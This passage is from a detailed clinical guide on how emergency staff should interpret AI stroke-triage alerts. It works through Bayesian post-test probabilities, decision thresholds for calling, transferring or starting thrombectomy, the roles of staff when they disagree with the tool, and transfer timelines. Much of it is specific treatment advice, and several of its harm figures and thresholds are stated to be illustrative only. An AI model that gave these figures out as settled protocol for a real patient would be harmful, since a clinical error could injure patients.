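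The same thing probably happened at King's. Chan and colleagues' patients included 12 with a blockage in M2 or the next segment, M3, and the software flagged four. The other eight did not count as missed LVOs under the study's definition. If all eight were among the 64 patients for whom the absence of an alert was counted as correct, nine of the 65 patients without an alert (14%) had a blocked artery, including the one counted as a missed LVO. Another 14 CTAs never reached the software because of technical problems, and three of those showed an LVO. A doctor who took the absence of an alert to mean no LVO, without checking that the software had analysed the scan, would have been wrong about four of 79 patients (5%), even by the study's narrow definition.

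Bleed alerts follow the same pattern. A pooled analysis of earlier studies, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, estimates that 50–61% of alerts are right in unselected emergency patients, while fewer than 2% of scans without an alert contain a bleed. It concludes that staff can confidently give those scans lower priority. That may be reasonable for managing a reading queue, but an average across all emergency department head scans does not apply to a patient about to receive a clot-dissolving drug.

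### Bayes' rule for one patient

To apply group results to one patient, the physician needs a *pre-test probability*, the chance that this patient has an LVO before anyone considers the tool's output. If the physician knows nothing about the patient, this probability is the prevalence. Symptoms and examination findings then raise or lower it.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a result should shift that estimate. It compares how often the result occurs in people who have the condition with how often it occurs in people who do not. With the King's figures:

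- Likelihood ratio of an alert = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.923 ÷ 0.147 = 6.3
- Likelihood ratio of no alert = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.077 ÷ 0.853 = 0.09

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result carried no information. Bayes' rule then takes its simplest form when probabilities are written as odds, the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it:

**post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio**

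If the physician puts the woman's chance of an LVO at 50%, the odds are 1. With no alert, the odds become 1 × 0.09 = 0.09, which is a probability of about 8% (0.09 ÷ 1.09). This is higher than the 1.5% risk suggested by the group figure of 98.5%, because that figure is an average over patients who mostly had a much lower chance of an LVO to begin with.

Suppose a younger patient has a tingling hand and a history of migraine, and the physician puts the chance of an LVO at 5%, or odds of 0.053. An alert multiplies those odds by 6.3 to give 0.33, a probability of about 25%. The alert is probably false, but the estimated chance of an LVO is now five times as high, so someone should look at the scan at once.

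| Pre-test probability | After an alert | After no alert | After no alert, suspected M2 blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 15% | 53% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 50% | 86% | 8% | 26% |
| 80% | 96% | 27% | 59% |

The last column uses a lower sensitivity, 69.2%, which *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2026) quotes for M2 blockages. This raises the likelihood ratio of no alert from 0.09 to 0.36, so at a pre-test probability of 50%, the chance of a blockage after no alert is still about 26%. That figure is only an illustration, because its sensitivity and specificity come from different sources, and it may well be too low. At King's, RAPID CTA found four of 12 blockages beyond M1. With that sensitivity and the same specificity, the remaining chance would be about 44%.

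The 50% starting estimate for the woman is rough. Her severe weakness, loss of speech and deviated gaze put her between Olivé-Gadea and colleagues' ambulance-scale group (35%) and their specialist-selected group (84%). Without an alert, her chance of a clot in M1 or the carotid would be about 5% if she started at 35%, and about 32% if she started at 84%. Whether any of these chances is low enough to wait for the radiologist depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which Bayes' rule doesn't account for.

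The sensitivity is also uncertain because it is based on 13 patients. If RAPID CTA had missed two of them instead of one, the 8% would have been 15%.

### Strong alerts and weak ones

The calculation so far treats every alert alike, but the score or band behind an alert can matter more than the alert itself.

Ha and colleagues report RAPID CTA's accuracy at several cut-offs, so its alerts can be separated by strength. The percentages imply that about 40 of its 44 correct alerts, but only one of its 13 false alerts, were in the band with the greatest loss of vessel density. Of the roughly 16 alerts in the next band, four were correct. That 25% is slightly below the 30% of all patients in the study who had an LVO, so an alert in the weaker band barely changed the likelihood of an LVO. These numbers are small, and another hospital would not get exactly the same split, but it is worth opening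 the result to see how strong the asymmetry is.

*A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* divides the JLK LVO program's scores into four bands, from "unlikely" (0–20%) to "suggestive" (90–100%), because the bands estimated the chance of an LVO more reliably than a mathematical correction of the raw score did.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Bayes' rule is a theorem, so a wrong answer means that at least one input was wrong. The input most likely to be wrong is the assumption that the tool's error rate is the same whatever the patient's symptoms. *Likelihood ratios*, an introduction for clinicians, describes these ratios as "immune to the prevalence". That is true of the formula, but a hospital with fewer LVOs usually also has different patients, perhaps including more of the kind the tool gets wrong.

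Clinical signs and tool errors may also share a cause. The collaterals that hid many of the missed clots in the Korean study also keep brain tissue alive, so patients whose clots the tool misses probably tend to have milder symptoms. If so, the lack of an alert is weaker evidence in a mild stroke than the table suggests, and stronger evidence in a severe one. But severely affected patients may also move more during the scan, which would have the opposite effect. Without error rates broken down by severity, nobody can say how much to adjust the 8%, or be sure in which direction.

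Two results from the same images need still more caution. In that study, RAPID CTA and JLK LVO missed six of the same patients, when independent errors would have led to only one or two shared misses. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two such products would therefore badly overstate the reassurance when the second also gives no alert. A doctor makes the same mistake by glancing at the CTA, seeing that the two sides look alike, and then counting the lack of an alert as separate confirmation, because the collaterals that make the two sides look alike may also be why the software gave no alert.

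The clinician has to estimate the pre-test probability before seeing the output, because an estimate made afterward is no longer independent of it. Suppose a physician would have said 50% but, after noticing that there was no alert, says 30%. Applying the likelihood ratio to 30% gives about 4%, half the correct figure, because the same result has been counted twice. The physician can avoid this by settling on a number from the examination alone before opening the application. A thrombectomy specialist who first hears of the patient through the alert cannot do this.

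## When should a clinician override the tool?

The woman with the weak right side has an unread CTA and no alert, and her chance of an LVO in the carotid or M1 is about 8%. Whether 8% is enough to act on depends on how much acting would help if she has an LVO and how much harm it would do if she doesn't. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) is still the standard account of this trade-off.

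Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case and H the harm of acting needlessly. If the probability of an LVO is p, acting gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. The two balance when p × B = (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

**threshold = H ÷ (H + B)**

The clinician should act if the probability of an LVO is above the threshold. If failing to act on a true case is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, the threshold is 10%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H).

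The tool's output affects the decision only by changing p, which the clinician then compares with the threshold as usual. Under this rule, an override needs no special justification. A physician who calls the thrombectomy centre even though the tool raised no alert has concluded that p is still above the threshold for calling.

### What an hour's delay costs

The best evidence on B comes from HERMES, which pooled patients from five thrombectomy trials. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, thrombectomy raised the share of patients with less disability by 39 percentage points when the expected time from first symptoms to the start of the procedure was three hours. The gain was 30 points at six hours and 16 at eight, when it was no longer statistically significant.

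Among the 390 patients in whom thrombectomy largely restored blood flow, each extra hour of delay lowered the share who were living independently three months later by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.3). That is one fewer patient living independently for about every 19 delayed by an hour. The delay had no clear effect on deaths.

Zhou and colleagues cite the STRATIS registry, in which transferred patients had a median treatment delay of 110 minutes and a rate of independence 7.8 points lower than other patients. This is similar to the 9.5-point loss predicted for that delay at 5.2 points an hour. Neither figure comes from randomising patients to fast or slow treatment, so some of the difference may be due to other differences between patients treated early and late.

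Time seems to matter less after six hours, but the evidence for this doesn't justify slowing down. It comes from trials that used advanced imaging to select patients between 6 and 24 hours, in which the benefit varied little with time. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that these trials kept no detailed record of the patients they turned away. Someone whose brain tissue died during the wait would never have entered the trial.

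### Thresholds for calling, transferring and treating

The 5.2 points can serve as B for an action that saves an hour. No comparable measurement exists for H here, so the harms in this table, also in percentage points of independence, are only illustrative. A harm of 1 point for a needless transfer means that 100 needless transfers are as bad as one person losing their independence.

| Action | Alternative | H | B | Threshold |
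|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a specialist to look at the CTA | Wait an hour for the report | 0.05 | 5.2 | 1% |
| Send the patient for thrombectomy | Wait an hour for the report | 1 | 5.2 | 16% |
| Send the patient for thrombectomy | Wait ten minutes for a specialist's reading | 1 | 0.87 | 54% |
| Start thrombectomy | Wait ten minutes for a specialist's reading | 3 | 0.87 | 78% |

The threshold for asking someone to look is very low, and it stays low even when the assumptions change considerably. If a needless call were ten times as harmful as in the table, the threshold would still be only 9%.

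The thresholds for transfer and thrombectomy are higher partly because a needless one does more harm, and partly because a specialist may be available to read the scan first. If the specialist can read it within ten minutes, acting without that reading saves at most ten minutes. This is why the threshold for the same ambulance journey rises from 16% to 54% once a specialist is available.

The woman's 8% chance of an LVO is well above the threshold for a call and below the threshold for a transfer. The physician should ask for an urgent reading and use it to decide whether to transfer her. That decision would be closer if nobody could read the scan for an hour. If the physician had put her chance of an LVO at 84% before the scan, it would still be about 32% after the tool gave no alert, which is high enough to transfer her.

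Pauker and Kassirer describe two thresholds for the probability of disease, one for testing and one for treating without further tests. Testing is the right course when the probability falls between them. In a suspected LVO, the test is usually just a qualified person looking at an existing scan, so skipping it makes sense for few patients.

The original rule gives benefits and harms equal weight, but Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for patients who weigh them differently. If the woman's family thought a needless transfer twice as bad as the table assumes, the threshold with an hour's wait would be 28%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that doctors' actual thresholds have often differed from those the rule gives, which is one reason few clinicians use it.

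B also depends on which artery is blocked. The guideline strongly recommends thrombectomy for blockages of the internal carotid artery and M1. For M2 blockages, it calls the procedure reasonable, with uncertain benefits, if the branch is dominant (supplying at least half of the middle cerebral artery's territory) and the patient arrives within six hours. It recommends against thrombectomy for other M2 branches. In pooled trial data, 58% of patients with M2 blockages were independent after thrombectomy, compared with 40% without it. However, a more recent trial, ESCAPE-MeVO, found no benefit in its 122 patients with blockages near the start of M2.

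The clots that tools miss most often are also the ones treatment is least certain to help. If the benefit of saving an hour were half as large for M2 clots, the transfer threshold with an hour's wait would rise from 16% to 28%. The threshold for asking someone to look at the images would still be only 2%, and only the images can show whether a blocked branch is dominant.

### Why dismissing an alert needs a qualified reading

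If a physician suspects a stroke despite no alert and is wrong, the only consequence is that a specialist spends a few minutes checking a normal CTA. Dismissing an alert, however, can stop care. Staff may cancel the ambulance and leave the scan in the queue, and nobody may look at it again until the routine report. If the alert was right, that wait delays the patient's treatment.

Dismissing an alert therefore requires evidence strong enough to lower the probability substantially. Suppose a patient had a 15% chance of an LVO before the scan and has a 53% chance after an alert. The physician cannot dismiss the alert just because the symptoms seemed mild, since the 15% already accounts for them. The new evidence has to come from the images, the patient's history or a fresh examination.

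A qualified reader's report is the strongest such evidence, but it is not conclusive. In the region that Andersson and colleagues studied, radiologists' routine reports identified about four in five known blockages. If a reader with that detection rate almost never reports a blockage that isn't there, a report of no blockage has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. It would lower the patient's probability of a blockage from 53% to 18%. For the patient with a tingling hand and a history of migraine, it would lower the probability from 25% to 6%.

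By contrast, someone who seldom reads CTAs and would miss half of all blockages could lower the 53% only to about 36%. These figures assume that the reader's errors are independent of the software's. A reader who rechecks a flagged artery may well do better than the average routine report, but a second qualified reading is still worth getting if the patient has severe signs.

When no qualified reader is available, staff should leave the alert in place and act on it. The patient's 53% is far above the 16% threshold for transfer when a report is an hour away, and the thrombectomy centre can read the images while the ambulance is on the road.

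### Six situations

In this table, a qualified reader is someone whom the hospital authorises to interpret that type of scan. Local protocols determine who that is.

| Situation | What to check | What must not wait | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert, but severe signs | Whether the software finished; M1, M2 and the basilar artery on the images | Thrombolysis, if the patient is eligible; an urgent reading | Any treating clinician may ask for a reading; the physician and thrombectomy specialist decide on transfer |
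| Alert, but no visible blockage | The flagged side, each M2 branch, narrowed arteries, earlier scans | A qualified reading; preparations for transfer | A qualified reader of CTA |
| Alert, but the signs do not fit | Side of the weakness; past surgery; old blockages; a repeat examination | A qualified reading | The reader together with the clinician who examined the patient |
| Scan out of scope or of poor quality | Product labelling; dye, movement and metal | A human reading, or a repeat scan if nobody can read the first | A qualified reader decides whether the images are adequate |
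| Bleed alert before thrombolysis | Shape and position of the bright area; earlier scans | An immediate reading of the plain CT | A qualified reader of plain CT, with the physician giving the drug |
| Score or map that would exclude the patient | Time since onset; the score by eye; the estimated core | Referral to the thrombectomy centre | The thrombectomy specialist, with the patient or family |

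#### No alert, but severe signs

The woman's first treatment, thrombolysis, does not depend on whether she has an LVO. For eligible patients within 4.5 hours of onset, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend starting it as quickly as possible, without waiting for a CTA or perfusion scan. A plain CT is enough for this decision in most patients. Staff should also measure her blood glucose before treatment, because very low or very high glucose can mimic a stroke. They should not wait to see whether the drug works before arranging thrombectomy, because the delay makes a good outcome less likely.

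The absence of an alert is least reassuring when the signs point to the brainstem, for example in a patient who is drowsy with double vision and weakness on both sides. Many tools do not cover the basilar artery, and missing a blockage there can seriously harm the patient. In two Chinese trials, about 46% of patients with a basilar blockage had a good outcome after thrombectomy, compared with 23–24% with medical treatment alone. The guideline now strongly recommends thrombectomy within 24 hours for patients who score at least 10 on the NIHSS, had little or no disability before the stroke and have only mild damage on the scan.

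#### Alert, but no visible blockage

The right response depends on which scan the alert came from. On a CTA, a qualified reader can follow the flagged artery and often find what triggered the alert, such as a severe narrowing. The reader should still tell the stroke team about the narrowing, because it may have caused the stroke.

A reader who sees no LVO on a plain CT has weak grounds for dismissing the software's alert, because expert readers miss more LVOs on these scans than the software does. Rereading the scan is not enough, and the patient needs a CTA. Zhou and colleagues suggest using plain-CT alerts to prompt vascular imaging or specialist review, but warn that false alerts would mean more unnecessary scans and more work for staff. If the hospital cannot perform a CTA promptly, the physician should discuss a transfer with the thrombectomy centre.

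#### Alert, but the signs do not fit

A clot in the left middle cerebral artery usually weakens the right side of the body. If the software flags the left side of the brain and the patient's left arm is weak, the scan result and the examination don't match. The alert may be false, it may reflect an old blockage or a bypass, or the first examination may have missed something. The NIHSS gives more weight to left-brain deficits, so a patient with a large stroke in the right side of the brain can have a misleadingly low score. The person who examined the patient and the person who read the scan have to work out together which explanation is correct.

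A patient with mild symptoms may not be a candidate for thrombectomy even if the LVO is real. The guideline's recommendations for carotid and M1 blockages apply to NIHSS scores of 6 or more, and it lists thrombectomy at lower scores as a question for future trials. A patient who can no longer walk may score only 2, but the guideline still classes that deficit as disabling and recommends thrombolysis if the patient is otherwise eligible. Staff should keep examining patients with low scores, because a rising score can change the decision.

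#### Scan out of scope or of poor quality

If the tool was not designed for the artery in question, or the scan is badly blurred, the output provides little information about the patient. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the physician should return to the estimate made before the scan. For the woman, the estimate rises from 8% back to 50%, which is above the transfer threshold when a reading is an hour away. A poor scan can therefore justify a transfer that a good scan with no alert would not.

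*The accuracy of automated computer-aided diagnosis for stroke imaging*, an older review by Wardlaw, Mair and colleagues, reports that slice thickness and the make of scanner can also affect the output. Software agreed less well with experts when patients had old strokes or white matter disease, both common in older people. Newer versions may perform better, but the studies that kept difficult scans in the analysis often had worse results.

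A radiographer who sees the patient move or the dye injection fail may be the first to know that the tool's output is unreliable, and should say so. A qualified reader can sometimes interpret a scan that the software cannot.

#### Bleed alert before thrombolysis

A clinician who dismisses an alert for a suspected bleed then gives a thrombolytic, which is a dangerous drug. The guideline accepts that fast treatment means some patients will receive thrombolysis for what turns out to be a migraine or a seizure, because it causes bleeding in only about 0.5% of them. That figure applies to patients with no bleed on the scan, and staff should not use it to justify treating someone with a suspected bleed.

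Delaying thrombolysis briefly to check a bleed alert is worthwhile, because giving the drug to a patient who is already bleeding could be fatal. Prabhakaran and colleagues put the expected absolute benefit of thrombolysis at about 8%, and a ten-minute delay loses only part of that. But many bleed alerts are false, and if a false one goes unread for an hour, an eligible patient could lose much of the benefit.

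The physician should hold the drug and get the plain CT read at once. Meanwhile, staff can prepare the dose and do the CTA. If the reader recognises the bright area as calcium or a cyst, ideally because it was there on an earlier scan, treatment can go ahead. If the reader is unsure, the physician should not override the alert.

#### A score or map that would exclude the patient

Criteria for thrombectomy have widened, so an output that would once have ruled a patient out may no longer do so. For carotid and M1 blockages within six hours, the guideline now strongly recommends thrombectomy for patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 10, an NIHSS score of at least 6, and little or no earlier disability. In the same window, it describes thrombectomy as reasonable for selected patients under 80 with an ASPECTS of 0 to 2. Between 6 and 24 hours, it strongly recommends thrombectomy for patients with an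 ASPECTS of 6 to 10, and for selected patients under 80 with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5. A hospital that still excluded every patient with an ASPECTS below 6 would deny some of them a treatment the guideline recommends.

The score may also be wrong. In three studies of Brainomix's software that Wardlaw and colleagues reviewed, sensitivity for early damage ranged from 44% to 83% and specificity from 57% to 93%. Someone qualified should rescore the scan by eye before a low score affects treatment.

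Perfusion maps deserve similar caution. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite AURORA, a pooled analysis of patients treated after six hours, which found no evidence that the benefit of thrombectomy differed between patients selected by strict perfusion or similar criteria and those selected in other ways. They also note that low blood flow on a map predicts tissue death but does not prove that the tissue has died.

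The specialist need not always override an unfavourable score. In trials of patients with large areas of damage, 19.5% were independent after thrombectomy and 7.5% without it, so most remained dependent either way. One exploratory analysis found no functional benefit from thrombectomy, and more brain swelling, in patients with at least 26 mL of very dark tissue on CT. The thrombectomy specialist has to weigh these risks with the patient or family. The referring hospital's job is to make sure that nobody decides whether to treat based on the software's score before the specialist has seen the scan.

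### When overriding makes results worse

The case for overriding the tool assumes that a clinician who disagrees with it has a fair chance of being right, which is doubtful on plain CT. In Zhou and colleagues' figures for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an LVO, the software detects 156 of the LVOs and expert readers detect 125. If staff acted on an alert only when an expert could also see the LVO, they could find at most 125 and would miss at least 31 that the software had detected. This rule would also remove some of the software's 92 false alerts, but the harm from a false alert here is mostly an unnecessary CTA.

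On CTA, software and readers are more evenly matched, but a reader's disagreement is still not strong evidence that the software is wrong. In the study by Andersson and colleagues, the software found blockages that the report missed on 42 scans and gave 11 false alerts, so when only the software flagged a blockage, it was right about four times in five. That proportion would be much lower with a less specific tool, or at a hospital with few LVOs, such as Scaringi and colleagues' hospital.

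Studies outside stroke care have looked at what happens when clinicians reject AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They were right in 96% of the 395 cases where they then accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 32% of the 104 where they rejected it.

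Professors rejected the AI's advice more often than residents did. They were right in 11 of 26 rejections, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents, so experience helped, but even the professors were wrong more often than right. These clinicians would probably have done better to override less, although the AI was not necessarily right whenever they were wrong, because there were several possible diagnoses.

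In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described why a person is justified in overriding a formula when they know something important that it does not take into account. Suppose a formula correctly predicts, week after week, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Meehl did not mean this as a general licence to override, because formulas usually predicted at least as well as experts did. Experts who often think they have found such an exception will do worse than the formula.

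Clinicians have good reason to discount an output when they have relevant information the software didn't use, such as a bypass operation, an old scan showing the same blockage, or a product label that excludes the basilar artery. "The arteries look open to me" is a weaker reason, because the software analysed the same arteries. It becomes a good reason only if the clinician can read that scan more accurately than the software, or has identified the feature that caused its error.

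*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* shows how a tool's results can differ in unusual patients, in this case children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones fragile. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 (88%). Most of the AI's errors were missed fractures. Five radiologists who agree are more reliable than one who dissents, so the result supports getting a second opinion more than overriding the tool on one's own.

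Deferring to the tool can also lead to errors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI help led inexperienced residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Their accuracy improved overall, but more than a quarter of these changes were from right to wrong.

The physician treating the woman may be no better than the software at reading a CTA, but has examined her, while the software analysed only her images. Her severe signs are a sound reason to ask for an urgent reading even though the software raised no alert. They would not be enough to dismiss an alert on another patient's scan.

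## Who should be called when staff and the tool disagree?

No published rule appears to specify whom to call when a clinician and a triage tool disagree about a patient who is still in the emergency department. The closest is the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, which covers the choice, testing and monitoring of AI tools but gives no procedure for a live disagreement. The college's council approved it at its 2026 annual meeting, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). Staff have to build a procedure from the rules on thrombectomy referral, urgent findings and conflicting reports. Those rules cover much of what they need, because a CTA that only the software has assessed is still an unread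 scan.

### Why the lack of an alert must never stop a call

Some pathways accept the software's output as grounds for a referral. North Bristol Trust's *Thrombectomy Referral Criteria* include a diagnosis of LVO at the referring hospital, made by a consultant radiologist or by a tool such as Rapid or Brainomix. An overnight alert meets this criterion immediately. If there is no alert and no radiologist is available, the criterion can't be met, and a doctor who followed the list literally would not refer the patient.

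The list allows exceptions. North Bristol Trust still considers patients outside its criteria, such as those with a basilar blockage, if the referring team thinks they would benefit. In New South Wales, the Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Endovascular clot retrieval referral pathway at a glance* also says a thrombectomy centre can accept such patients, but someone has to contact the centre for a consultation first.

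*Door-in-Door Out Best Practice Strategies*, from the Western States Task Force, an American Heart Association group, goes further. It advises hospitals to start arranging a transfer based on the examination, where appropriate, and says that staff may not need to wait for confirmation of an LVO. If they don't need to wait for confirmation, they have even less reason to wait for an alert. This is an inference, because none of these pathways addresses a tool that raises no alert. It is consistent with the FDA's warning that the software cannot rule out an LVO, and with the threshold of about 1% for asking a specialist to look.

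### What each person may decide

| Role | May decide alone | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or radiographer | To report worsening signs, movement, a failed dye injection or a scan the software did not process | These observations, to the treating physician and the reader; any question about what the images show, to a qualified reader |
| Emergency physician | To call the radiologist, stroke team or thrombectomy centre, and to warn the ambulance service | The CTA, to a qualified reader; the choice of thrombectomy, to the specialists |
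| On-call radiologist | What the images show, whatever the tool's output | An urgent finding, or a reading that contradicts an alert, by phone to whoever is now treating the patient |
| Stroke neurologist | Whether the signs fit a stroke, whether to give thrombolysis and whether to propose a transfer | The history and images, to the thrombectomy centre |
| Thrombectomy specialist | Whether the procedure is possible and worthwhile | A refusal and its reason, to the referring physician |

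Local protocols may divide the work differently. The specialists' rows largely follow the STARs' *Hyperacute stroke patient pathway*, a Scottish training resource. In that pathway, the local stroke physician consults a radiologist, an AI system or both, and decides whether the patient meets the criteria for treatment. A stroke physician at the thrombectomy centre then reviews the images, with an interventional neuroradiologist if necessary, and accepts or declines the transfer. Taken literally, the pathway would let the local physician consult only the AI, which would be a poor basis for deciding not to refer.

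Countries differ on what radiographers may say about a scan. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, staff who are not physicians should not interpret images, even provisionally. In the UK, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022) accepts that a radiographer may tell the referring team about a critical finding before the formal report. A British radiographer who notices what looks like a bleed can therefore ring the emergency department, while an American one should ask the radiologist to look. In either country, a radiographer can report that the patient moved, and a nurse can report that the patient has stopped lifting her arm, because neither is interpreting a scan.

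An emergency physician who does not read CTAs is not a qualified user under the American College of Radiology's AI parameter, even if the hospital sends that physician every LVO alert. The parameter defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could do the same task without the tool and can judge whether its output is valid. Oxford AHSN, an English health innovation network, took nearly the opposite view of Brainomix's software, writing that it let a non-specialist diagnose a blockage "with confidence" and refer the patient without waiting for a radiologist. The college's definition still allows the emergency physician to call anyone, and it is safer when the output is in dispute because someone who cannot read the scan cannot tell whether the tool is right.

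Radiologists already have a duty to phone about critical findings. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges lists acute stroke among these findings and wants a direct conversation, as well as the electronic report, when the patient needs immediate intervention. The time limit for findings such as bleeding in the skull is "within minutes", according to the NORCAL Group's *Develop a process for communicating results based on criticality*, which summarises the work of an American College of Radiology group.

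The rules also cover corrected reports. The Academy gives the example of a patient with right-sided weakness whose first CT report found no stroke and whose corrected report described early damage. The radiologist should alert the clinical team to a correction like that, and also to one that makes the findings less serious. The rule does not strictly apply when a radiologist finds open arteries on a scan the software flagged, because a software alert is not a report. But the radiologist should still phone the stroke team, who may already be acting on the alert.

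### Why calls should run alongside treatment

Door-in-door-out time is the interval between a patient's arrival at the first hospital and departure for the second. *Door-in-Door-out Times for Interhospital Transfer of Patients With Stroke* (Stamm, Royan and colleagues, 2023) reports this time for 108,913 stroke patients transferred from 1,925 hospitals in a US registry. The median was 174 minutes, and only 27.3% of patients left within the recommended 120. The median for patients eligible for thrombectomy was 132 minutes, so more than half of them also stayed longer than recommended.

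The Western States Task Force sets a stricter goal, that at least half of transferred patients with ischaemic stroke leave within 90 minutes. A later study of more than 20,000 transfers found that 26% met that limit, according to the University of Michigan's *Stroke survivors miss critical treatment, face greater disability*. Patients who left between 91 minutes and three hours after arrival had a 29% lower chance of thrombectomy, and those who left after more than four and a half hours had a 65% lower chance. Delay may not explain all of the difference, because severely affected patients are more likely to be candidates for thrombectomy, and in the earlier registry study those with an NIHSS score above 12 left about 67 minutes sooner than those who scored 0 or 1.

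Much of the avoidable delay comes from doing tasks one after another. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to prepare and give thrombolysis, 15 for a distant specialist to view the CTA, and 30 for an ambulance to arrive. These steps take an hour in sequence, but half an hour if staff start them together. The task force recommends working in parallel, along with transfer agreements that guarantee acceptance, an ambulance on standby and a handover to the crew before it arrives. One physician cannot do all this, so somebody has to be free to make the calls while others treat the patient.

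### One transfer, minute by minute

The times below are illustrative. As before, the woman arrives an hour after her first symptoms, and the nearest thrombectomy centre is an hour away.

| Minutes after arrival | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ambulance crew has phoned ahead. The emergency physician scores her at 18 on the NIHSS and puts her chance of an LVO at 50%. A nurse checks her glucose. |
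| 12 | The radiographer does the plain CT and CTA in one session. A second nurse warns the ambulance service of a likely transfer. |
| 20 | A remote radiologist reads the plain CT and finds no bleed. The stroke neurologist, on a video link, recommends thrombolysis. |
| 24 | The application shows that it has processed the CTA and raised no alert. The physician rings the thrombectomy centre. |
| 28 | A nurse gives the drug. The centre's stroke physician opens the CTA. |
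| 34 | The stroke physician sees a clot at the start of a dominant M2 branch and brings the thrombectomy specialist into the call. |
| 40 | The specialist accepts her, and the ambulance service sends the crew. |
| 60 | The crew arrives, having taken the handover by phone. |
| 75 | She leaves. |
| 135 | She reaches the centre, 3 hours and 15 minutes after her first symptoms. |

Leaving at 75 minutes is fast but realistic. In a trial in Catalonia that Prabhakaran and colleagues describe, the median for local hospitals was 78 minutes. If the physician had waited an hour for a report before calling the centre, the woman would have left at about 135 minutes, close to the US median for patients eligible for thrombectomy.

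In the worked example from STARs' *Referring to the thrombectomy hub*, the senior clinician confirms three things before phoning: that the patient used to be independent, that she has a new, severe ischaemic stroke, and that the CTA shows a blocked large artery. The physician in this case can confirm only the first two and is calling to find out about the third. It is better to begin the call with the signs, when they started and the fact that nobody has read the CTA, and to mention the tool last, because a specialist who hears first that the AI found nothing may look less carefully.

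Under NICE's guidance, stroke centres should make sure that professionals at another site can review shared images, and that the images are good enough to review. The remote review at 28 minutes depends on this. The shared images have to mean the whole CTA, since a tool that raised no alert has no flagged image to send. There is good evidence for remote reading of plain CT. In trials cited by Prabhakaran and colleagues, stroke neurologists reading remotely agreed with an expert panel on 95.4% of scans. Those trials concerned thrombolysis, so they provide little evidence of how often a remote reader would find a small clot on a CTA.

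The clot in this example is in a place where the benefit of thrombectomy is uncertain, so the specialist could reasonably have declined. The woman would then have stayed where she was, and the call would have done her no harm.

### When the software is down

Many hospitals use the same product to raise alerts and share images, so an outage can stop both. One stakeholder said in NICE's *Committee papers* that images took at least 20 minutes longer to arrive through the ordinary NHS system. That is one person's estimate, but it is a good reason to start sending the CTA through that system as soon as the scan ends.

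The American College of Radiology's AI parameter asks practices to train users to work without the tool, and to have a way of telling everyone affected how long an outage may last and what to do meanwhile. Each practice should also decide in advance who has the authority to take a faulty tool offline. The parameter leaves the details to the practice. For stroke, a workable procedure would be:

1. Whoever notices the failure tells the emergency physician and the on-call radiologist by phone.
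2. The radiologist moves suspected-stroke CTAs to the top of the reading queue by hand.
3. Staff send the images by the ordinary route, and the physician calls the thrombectomy centre on the strength of the examination.
4. When the software comes back, the radiologist checks that someone has read every stroke scan from the outage.

The first three steps also work for a single scan that the software could not process. A patient expert told NICE's committee that such failures might delay diagnosis and treatment.

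### At night

At night, a radiologist from an outside company who has never met the patient or the local team may read the scan. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges includes third-party providers in its definition of an imaging department, so the duty to communicate urgent findings applies to them too. Hospitals may have daytime staff who chase unread reports, but out of hours the Academy wants the person who reads the scan to phone the result through. Every request therefore needs a phone number that someone will answer at night. The emergency physician should also tell the remote radiologist which side is weak and when the weakness started, and ask them to read the CTA as well as the plain CT.

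Prabhakaran and colleagues consider a telephone consultation with a specialist useful for deciding on thrombolysis and considering thrombectomy when a hospital has neither a stroke specialist nor a video link to one. But the American College of Radiology warns that informal readings may be done on a poor screen, without earlier scans or an adequate history. A specialist's quick look at the scan on a phone can be enough to start a transfer, but a formal reading should still follow.

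Staff also need to know which centre is open. *Michelle Mason*, a coroner's report (Long, 2025), describes a 45-year-old woman who died of a stroke caused by a basilar clot. A doctor first reviewed her about six hours after she became ill, and there was no local thrombectomy service. Staff considered sending her elsewhere but thought it was too late. One of the coroner's concerns was that clinicians outside stroke medicine in Lancashire did not understand when and where thrombectomy was available. In another case, *Barry Myers* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), the local service was closed out of hours and there were missed opportunities to transfer the patient to another centre.

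A hospital can prevent some of this by keeping a second centre's number next to the first and setting a time limit for calling it. North Bristol Trust takes referrals online and tells hospitals to phone if they have had no response in ten minutes, and it gives further numbers to try after that.

### When a senior colleague sides with the tool

A senior colleague called by the physician may say that the AI found nothing and the scan can wait for the morning report. If the colleague hasn't opened the CTA, this opinion adds nothing to the tool's output, and the physician should ask directly whether anyone has followed the M2 branches and the basilar artery on the original images.

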